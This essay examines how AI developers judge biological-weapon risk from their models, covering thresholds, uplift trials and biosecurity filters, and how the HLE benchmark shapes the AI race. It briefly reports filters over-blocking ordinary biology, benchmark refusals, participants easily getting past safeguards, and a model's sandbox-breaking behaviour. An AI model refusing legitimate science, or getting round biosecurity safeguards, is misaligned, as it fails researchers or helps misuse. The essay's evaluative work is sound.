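Since 2025, strong safeguards for biology have become the default for leading models. OpenAI released three models in July 2026, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all of them as High in biology, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. A developer that expects every new model to pass the threshold has less need for a test to decide when to add safeguards.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. The Fable versions are open to everyone and block a wide range of biology requests, while the Mythos versions have looser restrictions and go to organisations Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

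The filters also affected ordinary scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 then blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead.

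So a score for Mythos doesn't measure how much help a Fable user can get. Virologists at an approved laboratory may have access to nearly all the ability that VCT tests, while a member of the public gets a weaker model's answer or a refusal. The risk to the public depends partly on how well Anthropic checks its customers, which a set of questions can't test.

### From known weapons to new ones

Anthropic now distinguishes two levels of danger. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, an online digest of Anthropic's definitions, describes this as help with known weapons. A model has CB-2 capabilities if it could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to design a novel weapon.

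In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. According to *Section 2*, the model could give specific information that saved even experts substantial time. Since then, most of the argument has been about CB-2.

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June, was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. In July, Anthropic again placed a new model, Claude Opus 5, at CB-1 and not CB-2.

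The company reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on the company's biology and chemistry tests. It also retained several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, which limited its ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic released it with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

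The November decision on Claude Mythos 5.2 drew heavily on exercises in which teams used the model to write technical reports. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes the main results from the system card. One scenario involved phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in the two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

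These time savings are large, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at literature review and computation but poor at judging what was new or important.

This is again rule-out reasoning, but it relies on expert judgement instead of a question set. Anthropic argues that a model able to replace top specialists would not make such mistakes, and that Mythos 5.2 still makes them. VCT can't help much with this question because it covers how to rescue a standard experiment and doesn't test whether a model can decide which research idea is worth pursuing.

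The evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion for Mythos 5.2, but that conclusion depends on weaknesses in the model that could disappear quickly. A team with good scientific judgement of its own might also need Mythos 5.2 only for the work the model already does well. The teams included phage experts and their reports still scored badly on feasibility, which makes this less of a worry for now.

### How high is too high?

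The most common complaint about these decisions is that outsiders don't know what result would have changed them. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, but asked what number would have put it above. He described Anthropic's process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", and doubted that it would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. He had already argued in *Claude Opus 4.6*, written in February 2026, that the company's evaluation process was breaking down, though he thought it had reached the right answer for that model.

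The version of its policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on fixed thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. The company now publishes regular Risk Reports on all of its models together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August shows that the company changed the CB-2 threshold itself over the summer. The change came between two models that it judged to be below CB-2, which makes the two judgements harder to compare.

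Companies can reasonably defend this flexibility. In 2024 they had no good way of knowing what VCT score would mean real danger, and a fixed cutoff at the virologists' average would have treated GPT-4o as a serious biological risk. Mythos Preview had also saturated many of Anthropic's concrete tests, so those tests alone would have given the company little basis for a decision. But the more a decision depends on overall judgement, the harder it is for anyone to show that a company broke its own policy. Companies could reduce this problem by writing down before each test what results would worry them, even if they still used judgement to make the final decision.

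Hendrycks and Hiscott complain that a real virologist would fall below some companies' thresholds. Anthropic's shift of attention to CB-2, which is about replacing extremely specialised experts, gives their complaint some support. The complaint would be much stronger if Anthropic had dropped the CB-1 threshold when its models passed it, but the company has kept the CB-1 safeguards in place while it debates CB-2.

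### Companies marking their own work

A company that finds its model dangerous has to pay for safeguards, turn away some customers and perhaps delay a release, so it has a reason to judge close cases in its own favour. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* used public evidence to examine one such case. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model was probably below CB-2, but were less satisfied with how the company had reached that view.

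The decision relied on long exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, replacing one or two could change the result. Anthropic had apparently introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026, so there was little else to check the experts' opinions against.

The reviewers also suspected that one automated test underestimated the model. People had two to three hours for a task on designing RNA sequences, while the model had limited computing and text. They estimated that people had received two to ten times as many resources. If they are right, the model might have done better with more resources, so its result is weak evidence for ruling anything out.

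They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities before release, although it had given outsiders a version to test for other risks. They proposed letting an independent group see the private data behind the decision and publish its conclusions. SecureBio had already reviewed one of Anthropic's recent Risk Reports in a similar way.

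Anthropic has since named more outside testers. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design and METR, and the UK AI Security Institute joined them for Mythos 5.2. Frontier Design appears to be the group that helped Meta write its biology questions, so it may well have tested for biological risk, but the announcement doesn't specify what it tested for. OpenAI's outside testing is easier to assess because SecureBio publishes its own reports with scores and criticisms.

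Outside testing has limits too. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for only a week, from 2 to 9 April 2026, and did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards. SecureBio called the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "a critical biosecurity consideration". The release decision was OpenAI's, and it released the model later that month with High safeguards.

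## Does a high virology score mean AI can help someone do dangerous biology?

Not by itself. A high score shows that a model gives good advice when a virologist has written the question. For that advice to lead to harm, four things have to be true:

- The model answers practical questions correctly.
- The person using it can ask the right questions and tell good answers from bad ones.
- The person can carry out the advice in a laboratory.
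- Someone who wants to do harm can therefore achieve more than they could have without AI.

VCT tests only a model's answers to virology troubleshooting questions. A specialist has already picked out the relevant details in each question, so the score can't show what would happen if a beginner had to describe the problem. The test also involves no lab work. Researchers have run trials in which people use AI for biology tasks, both at a computer and in a laboratory. They can't run one with real attackers, so they have to judge what AI would change for an attacker from history and indirect evidence.

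### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, many of them at Scale AI or SecureBio, tested whether novices can get good answers from a model. Over two months, ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered questions from six benchmarks, including VCT and HLE, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer computer task each, either with AI or without it. The models included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

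The main result was that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This number is an odds ratio, which makes the effect sound a little bigger than it was. If 5% of answers are right without AI, the odds of a right answer are 0.05/0.95. Multiplying the odds by 4.16 and converting back to a percentage gives

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times4.16\approx0.22,\qquad \frac{0.22}{1+0.22}\approx0.18.$$

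So accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to about 18%. The effect is still large, and it was larger on some of the individual tests.

| | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | |
| HPCT (high-risk pathogens) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| MBCT (molecular biology) | | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |
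| HLE | | 27.8% | | 21.1% (best) |

The novices with AI beat the virologists on VCT, but they did much worse than the models could do alone. They had access to o3, which scored 43.8% on the full test, so copying its answers would probably have raised their score by about 16 percentage points.

Part of the problem was that the novices couldn't tell when a model was right. Most (83%) tried to check its answers, but those who deferred to it more tended to score higher. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

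HLE was an exception, since the novices with AI beat the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. But a few participants had found the HLE questions posted online, which could explain the result just as well. The team stopped collecting HLE data early because of this.

AI didn't help novices on a long virology design task, where they scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. The organisers had given everyone the key published paper, so a lot of AI's usual benefit may come from finding the right source.

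The study has three weaknesses as evidence about misuse. The VCT comparison depends on only ten people, and some participants in the study had experience testing language models. The novices could also give the virologists' questions to a model unchanged, so they never had to describe a failed experiment themselves.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on work, from Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

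The five tasks represented the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy instead of a dangerous one. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

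Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. This narrowly missed statistical significance, even with a one-sided test, which looks only for differences in AI's favour. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But that evidence is weakened because the analysis excludes people who dropped out and is one of several comparisons. The AI group also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

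Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group. The steps aren't independent, since anyone who completes a late step must have completed the earlier ones. But the pattern fits with AI helping people get started and make progress, even if few finished.

Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although most VCT questions include one.

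The models in this trial came from the same generation as those in the computer study. On VCT, novices with AI did much worse than o3 alone, and in the laboratory, novices with AI did no better on the core tasks than people using the internet. The tasks were different, so the results can't be compared directly, but they suggest that much of a model's apparent ability did not carry over to novices' laboratory work.

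### What the trial could and couldn't detect

A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will find a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for a power of 90%, assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks were much harder than expected, and because so few people in either group completed them, the trial had much less power than planned.

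If AI truly doubled the odds of success, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12.4%, or nine or ten people in the AI group instead of five. The trial had only a 36% chance of finding an effect of that size. If AI tripled the odds, the success rate would be about 17.5%, and the chance of finding the effect would be 73%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a doubling and moderate evidence against a tripling.

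To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no difference. It helps to apply the interval to a task that 20% of novices complete with the internet alone:

| Ratio | Success rate with AI |
|---|---|
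| 0.74 (bottom of the interval) | 15% |
| 1.00 (no effect) | 20% |
| 1.42 (best estimate) | 28% |
| 2.62 (top of the interval) | 52% |

The data are compatible with AI slightly lowering a novice's chances, leaving them unchanged, or doubling them. Under the statistical model, the probability of some benefit is about 85%. A threefold benefit lies outside the interval, so it is unlikely for these models and this kind of participant.

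The estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, even though a small benefit on each task could add up to a large one over the whole sequence.

This trial is strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists, since 73 of the 77 people with AI failed to complete the core tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. It does not prove that AI doesn't help novices, and it did not find a 42% improvement. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them will both improve.

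### Two smaller laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten of the laboratory's employees, all with no laboratory experience, tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded on their first try, as did one of the five with only the internet.

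This is very weak evidence that AI helped. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, dividing the ten people at random would still put at least three of those four in the AI group 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the other group, but its own counts of one success and then one more add up to two.

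The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. The text-based model did better, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Anthropic also ran a small laboratory study and saw no evidence of uplift. But even the people with only the internet did surprisingly well, which left AI little room to improve the results. In Hong's trial, by contrast, the core tasks were so hard that almost everyone failed. An informative trial needs tasks that some people can do without AI and many can't, and nobody seems good at predicting which tasks those are.

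### Bad hands or bad advice?

Novices with AI may have done so badly in Hong's trial because they lacked the manual skill to carry out good advice, or because the advice was wrong. Better models won't help much if the problem was skill, but if it was bad advice, the result could already be out of date.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and the think tank RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the answer in the participants' chat transcripts and lab notebooks. They focused on the task of joining pieces of DNA. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method, which required only reading and reasoning.

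According to the notebooks, many people in the AI group requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 who requested materials, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and 4 more used the wrong method. Only the other 29 had any chance of succeeding, and 12 of them (41%) did. The original analysis had made it look as if most people failed at the bench, because 56 of the 60 had asked for the right materials and only 12 succeeded.

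The transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice. Joe Torres, one of Hong's co-authors, also says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. If better advice had led all 60 people to choose correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who did choose correctly may have been more careful. Even in that group, more than half failed. Both explanations are therefore partly right, but bad advice mattered more than the first reports of the trial suggested.

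SecureBio left general molecular biology out of VCT, so a model could do well on the test and still give bad advice on joining DNA. The trial's models were chosen partly for their VCT scores, but they failed at something the test doesn't cover.

Correct answers from a 2026 model still aren't the same as a successful experiment. As of November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work. The best evidence on novices' hands-on work is therefore more than a year behind the models.

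### Trials with trained biologists

Most evidence from newer models comes from written work by people who already know biology. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute examined seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of how much its model helps people. Anthropic has continued these trials, and its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two in biology.

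In one study, biologists with PhDs wrote a virology laboratory protocol, and graders counted its critical failures. People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for people with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online note on the model, gives 11.6 for people with only the internet. Mythos Preview thus seems to have prevented more than half of the serious mistakes that trained people made without AI.

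However, nobody produced a complete protocol, and a procedure with four critical failures presumably doesn't work. The differences between models may be partly noise, since people using Opus 4.5 appear to have had fewer critical failures than people using its successor. In the other trial, which asked for plans in a catastrophic scenario, graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from AI and was likely to succeed.

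The later exercises with Mythos 5.2 had a similar result, with large time savings but low marks for feasibility. These trials show that AI helps trained people produce better documents faster, but not whether it would help them get further in a laboratory.

### The sceptics' case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence available at the end of 2024 and concluded that it didn't support the popular concern about AI and biological weapons. The best-known early warning came from an exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so it couldn't show that the chatbots had added anything. A RAND study with 45 people and an OpenAI study with 100 had such a group, and neither found a significant benefit from using AI.

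Several of the paper's co-authors worked at Cohere or Mistral, which develop AI models and would be burdened by tighter rules, but their criticism of the studies was fair. They also argued more broadly that information is only an early stage, and that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and skill. No study had connected better information to success in the later stages, and they asked researchers to analyse the whole chain from information to attack.

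Later studies have answered some of these questions. Zhang and colleagues compared AI with the internet and found that AI gave a large benefit on computer tasks. Hong and colleagues tested the question in a laboratory, and their result partly supports the sceptics. The studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed used models from the time of GPT-4, so their finding that current models posed no immediate risk is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But their request for evidence on the whole chain has still not been met, because Hong's participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project.

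A related objection concerns tacit knowledge. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from working beside a mentor, and that reading the entire internet can't replace it. Ouagrham-Gormley makes the argument from history in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. When the Soviet Union moved production of its anthrax weapon to a new site, the staff there had detailed protocols and samples but still took five years. They needed the original scientists to work beside them, and then three more years to adapt the process to local conditions. Some of the necessary knowledge is held by a team rather than by any single member.

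Unlike a protocol, an AI model can answer questions, but Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a beginner can't tell when its answers are wrong. Hong's trial supports this for the models of 2025. This argument weakens as models make fewer mistakes, because beginners then have fewer errors to catch.

The results for growing cells also complicate the argument. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. But more than half of the novices without AI succeeded, with help from videos. Some tacit knowledge is evidently easier to pick up than people thought. However, the Soviet case involved industrial-scale production, and success with one dish of cells is little evidence about work at that scale.

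### Treating expert help as dual-use

SecureBio doesn't treat a high VCT score as proof of danger, but it argues that the ability to give expert help is dual-use and that developers should control it accordingly. It suggests that public models should not provide expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm, while legitimate researchers keep access.

This position can hold even if some steps in the argument are weak. Restrictions that cover only a few methods and exempt approved scientists cause little disruption, so they are worth having even if misuse is unlikely. The case is weaker if filters block a lot of ordinary biology, or if people can get the same help elsewhere, for example from an open model without filters.

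Safeguards also have to work to justify their drawbacks. In the computer study, 89.6% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. That was in 2025, before strong filters became the default for leading models, so the figure is probably lower for those models now.

SecureBio goes further, writing that a first-year student can now describe a failed experiment and get guidance comparable to a senior colleague's. VCT supports this as a claim about the quality of the guidance, but the trials so far give much less reason to be confident that the student's experiment will then work.

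### Are trained people the ones to watch?

People with some training may gain more from AI than novices, who are the focus of most of the public debate. They know what to ask, notice many of the AI's mistakes, and can already do much of the hands-on work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the benefit may depend on what the user already knows, and that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The biologists who tested GPT-5.5 for SecureBio had a similar worry.

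One counterargument is that there are few such people, and they need less help. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. A ratio like 1.42 isn't enough to determine which group matters more, because that depends on the size of each group and how many of its members could already succeed.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose AI raises the share of 30,000 trained people who could carry out some dangerous project from 20% to 30%, which adds 3,000 capable people. Suppose it also doubles the share among ten million people with a little scientific education, from 0.01% to 0.02%. That adds only 1,000, although the relative increase is larger. If the share in the larger group rose to 0.1% instead, AI would add 9,000, and the novices would matter more. Almost none of these capable people would want to hurt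 anyone, and the trials don't measure intent.

VCT is probably a better guide to how much AI would help trained people than to how much it would help novices. Its questions are ones a working virologist would ask, in the language a virologist would use, and a virologist could act on the answers. So a model that scores 57% may be a real help to someone with expertise like that of the people who wrote the test. But Hong's trial and the Los Alamos pilot both recruited novices, so this prediction about trained people still needs testing in the laboratory.

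## Do hard exams speed up the race between AI companies?

The worry that HLE feeds the race between AI companies combines three claims. The first, that companies advertise their scores, is easy to document. The second, that the exam influences what developers train their models to do, has some evidence behind it. The third, that the exam speeds up AI progress overall, matters most for safety, but nobody has produced good evidence for it.

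### HLE in launch announcements

OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, ten days after HLE came out. The announcement included an HLE score of 26.6%, when no model in the exam's launch results had reached 10%. Systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)* notes that comparing an agent that can search with models that can't is uneven. OpenAI must also have built nearly all of the product before the exam was public, so HLE can't have been the reason for building it.

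| Date | Launch | HLE in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Deep Research (OpenAI) | 26.6%, with web search |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 18.8% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy (xAI) | 44.4% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 37.5%, without tools |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark (Meta) | 42.8% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 46.9% |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 54.0% |
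| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 41.4% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 60.9%, or 65.0% with tools |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Not in the opening pitch |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | Not in the main graphs |

Some announcements overstated the results. xAI called Grok 4 Heavy the first model to score 50% on HLE, but this was true only for the text-only questions. Google cited Gemini 3 Pro's score as a sign of "PhD-level reasoning", although HLE's organisers claim only that a high score shows expert-level performance on questions with definite answers.

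AI companies advertised with the exam most in the spring of 2026. Meta, Anthropic, Moonshot and OpenAI published scores between 8 and 23 April, according to There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products. The directory ranks Kimi K2.6 first with 54.0%, even though Anthropic reported 56.8% without tools for Mythos Preview that month.

OpenAI then seems to have lost interest in HLE. Anthropic's September table has no HLE score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Vellum pointed out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its next major model, opens with near-perfect scores on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive puzzles) and ExploitBench (cybersecurity). By then the best HLE scores with tools had stopped rising, so companies had little progress on the exam to advertise.

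HLE still counts towards other advertised scores. OpenAI's graphs for GPT-6.2 include the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 HLE questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, makes up 10% of that index, so a model that gains ten points on HLE-Diamond gains one point on the index. One point could be enough to take the lead, since Mowshowitz noted that the top models tied at 62 when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 ran slightly below its maximum effort.

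Companies even compete over who ranks the scores. The video-call company Zoom runs a separate ranking for agents that use tools. In Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, the company complains that Scale AI's official leaderboard leaves out such agents and that other rankings mix full-exam scores with text-only ones. As evidence of the confusion, it says that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all give the wrong answer when asked for the current record.

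### Research aimed at the exam

A company that advertises its exam score has a reason to raise it. It could train on the public questions, though errors in the answer key suggest that this explains little of the rise in scores so far. It could also train on new questions of the same kind, or build a better system around the same model.

In *SCOPE*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) raised the share of HLE questions solved from 14.2% to 38.6% by changing the system around the underlying models, without training the models. They started with a group of agents that search the web and analyse documents for a planning agent. While the agents work, another model reads the log of their actions and writes short guidelines, such as an instruction to try synonyms when a search finds little. The system adds these guidelines to the agents' instructions and keeps the most general ones for later questions.

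This improvement is smaller than it looks, because a question counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability $p$, then

$$1-(1-p)^2=0.386,$$

which gives $p\approx0.22$. Two attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so the rate for a single attempt is probably somewhere between 22% and 39%. The starting point was also low. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone solved 18.8%, more than the original system of agents that used it, so part of the gain came from repairing a system that had made its best component worse.

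SCOPE is also weak evidence that HLE directs research. Pei and colleagues used HLE mostly to advertise their method. They put the HLE result in their abstract, but they found the failures they wanted to fix in logs from two other benchmarks, GAIA and DeepSearch, and they used GAIA to measure what each component added.

The exam had a much larger role in *ReThinker* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly by people who work at Huawei. *ReThinker* presents its system as a remedy for the weaknesses of existing systems on HLE. Several copies of a model attempt each question with search and code, a critic stage looks for mistakes, and a selector chooses the final answer, going through more rounds when it is uncertain. With Gemini 3 Pro, the system scored 52.2% on the text-only questions, compared with 38.3% for Gemini 3 Pro with ordinary tools.

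Tang and colleagues tested the system's individual components on 500 of the questions that count towards the final score. If they used those results to decide which components to keep, they were tuning the system to the exam, and the final score is a little too high.

They also made their own training data. AI models started from 230 broad phrases in 23 fields, searched the web for more specialised terms, wrote expert-level questions about them and worked out solutions. A judge model then removed solutions with wrong answers. So a developer no longer needs to pay professors for HLE-style questions, although Scale AI and other data companies can supply those too. Developers rarely disclose what they buy, so outsiders can't tell how much of this material the data companies have sold.

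ReThinker gained about 14 percentage points on HLE and about 3 on each of two other benchmarks, GAIA and XBench. Gemini 3 Pro had less room to improve on those two because it already scored 79% on GAIA and 87% on XBench. ReThinker removed 23% of Gemini's errors on HLE, 12% on GAIA and 23% on XBench, so the method seems fairly general rather than built for one exam. However, GAIA and XBench each had only about a hundred questions, so a three-point gain is weak evidence either way.

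For the big developers, the evidence is more circumstantial. Reflection AI built Beam for "coding, reasoning, and agentic workloads", and the model's training tasks fall into groups such as software engineering, terminal use (operating a computer through typed commands), web search, and mathematics and science. Two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests terminal use, make up a quarter of the Artificial Analysis index, while HLE-Diamond makes up a tenth. Benchmarks may have shaped the choice of training tasks, but customers also want models that can do these things, and an academic exam isn't the most obvious influence.

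HLE's organisers expect developers to try to improve their scores. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* says that future models should become more accurate on HLE and use less computation.

If companies trained models on new questions like those in HLE, scores on the public and private questions would both rise, so comparing the two would not reveal the training. It would be better to compare the same models' scores on HLE and on an equally hard test that companies don't advertise. If HLE scores rose much faster, that would be good evidence that companies were training for the exam.

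### Would progress have been slower without HLE?

Steering research is different from speeding it up. Suppose a company moves 5% of its research effort to HLE-style questions without increasing its total budget. If this work improves the model's general abilities only half as much as the work it replaced, overall progress slows by 2.5%. If it improves them one and a half times as much, progress speeds up by 2.5%. In general, the change is

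$$\Delta = s\,(t-1),$$

where $s$ is the share of effort that moves and $t$ is how useful the new work is compared with the old. HLE-style training speeds up progress only if $t$ is greater than 1, and nobody outside the companies knows what $t$ is.

HLE could also increase AI companies' budgets. A good score might attract investors, or a rival's score might persuade a company to spend more than it had planned. This seems the more plausible way for HLE to speed up progress, because the companies compete for capital and a single number is easy to present to investors. Internal documents or testimony could show whether this happened, but none have become public.

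A statistical study would also struggle to separate HLE's effect from other causes. Models improved quickly on many tests after January 2025, but reasoning models and larger training runs arrived around the same time. Every leading developer could see HLE, so there was no comparison group. Researchers could still compare subjects. If models improved faster in subjects with many HLE questions than in similar subjects with few, and did so on unrelated tests as well, the exam would be a plausible cause. Mathematics would be a poor subject for such a study because companies had other strong reasons to work on it.

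Rankings can also put pressure on safeguards, even when they don't speed up research. According to DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE's questions, and its benchmark rankings fell significantly where testers counted refusals as failures. If the model could have answered 55% of the refused questions correctly, the refusals would have lowered its score by about five points. Its lead over Claude Opus 5 on Artificial Analysis's August leaderboard was only 0.6 points.

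Fable 5 avoided most of this penalty there by falling back to an older model, and there is no sign that benchmark scores influenced Anthropic's later decision to loosen its biology filters. But when a ranking counts every refusal as an error, a company can score higher by weakening its filters, so testers should report refusals separately.

### Who benefits from the exam?

Scale AI has the clearest commercial interest. It sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models. When every model fails a hard exam, those developers see that they need more expert knowledge, which Scale sells. HLE's reviewers came from Scale's Outlier platform, as Scale Labs notes, so the project also showed that Scale could recruit specialists in over a hundred subjects to check difficult questions.

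Meta's 49% stake in Scale added another conflict of interest, since Scale also ranks Meta's competitors. The *Nature* paper lists Alexandr Wang under Scale AI, although he had left for Meta by the time it came out. *Nature* received the manuscript on 7 May 2025, before the deal, which probably explains the old affiliation.

There is no evidence that Scale has used the exam to favour Meta. The organisers chose the original questions before the investment, and anyone can run the public set and check a score. Meta's Muse Spark also scored lower than models that Anthropic and Google had already released. The private questions are a greater concern because outsiders can't see them or check who has access. An independent organisation could hold those questions and publish the scores, which would remove most of the concern.

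Hendrycks's position is also complicated, because he has advised both xAI and Scale AI while running an organisation that argues for caution about AI. His role at Scale began in November 2024, two months after the call for HLE questions. xAI later featured the exam prominently in its announcement of Grok 4. To address concerns about conflicts of interest, Hendrycks has taken a salary of one dollar from each company and holds no equity in xAI. This removes most of the financial motive, but he still has working relationships with people whose models the exam ranks.

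These interests give readers a reason to want outside checks on HLE, but they don't show that the exam favors a particular company, and the errors auditors found hurt every developer's models. The more realistic problem is that nobody involved had much reason to ask whether another prominent ranking was needed. Scale gained a demonstration of its services, the Center for AI Safety gained attention, contributors could win money and co-authorship, and developers got a new score to announce.

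### The case for a public exam

People usually defend benchmarks by saying that they reveal an ability without creating it. This is true of any single test run. Deep Research was just as capable before OpenAI tested it on HLE, and keeping the score secret would not have made it less capable.

Large companies can also measure progress without public exams. One of the nine tests in OpenAI's graphs for GPT-6.2 is internal, and Artificial Analysis keeps several tests in its index private. If HLE had never existed, the leading developers would have used other difficult questions, including ones they could afford to commission. Outsiders such as academics and journalists would have lost more, because they can't inspect a company's private tests. FutureHouse, the Yale physicists and Alibaba's researchers could find faults in HLE because its questions were public.

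HLE's organisers argue that the exam gives scientists and policymakers a common reference point for discussing AI's direction, risks and governance needs. A common measure does make it harder for a company to choose the test that best suits its own model. But HLE scores were less comparable than this suggests, because they were based on different tools, graders and subsets of questions.

The defence also leaves out that researchers can use a test to decide what to build once they can run it cheaply and repeatedly, as Tang and colleagues may have done with their 500 questions. A public exam probably helps smaller developers and academic groups more than the leaders, because the leaders can more easily pay for their own. Whether this is a benefit depends partly on whether one welcomes more competition near the frontier.

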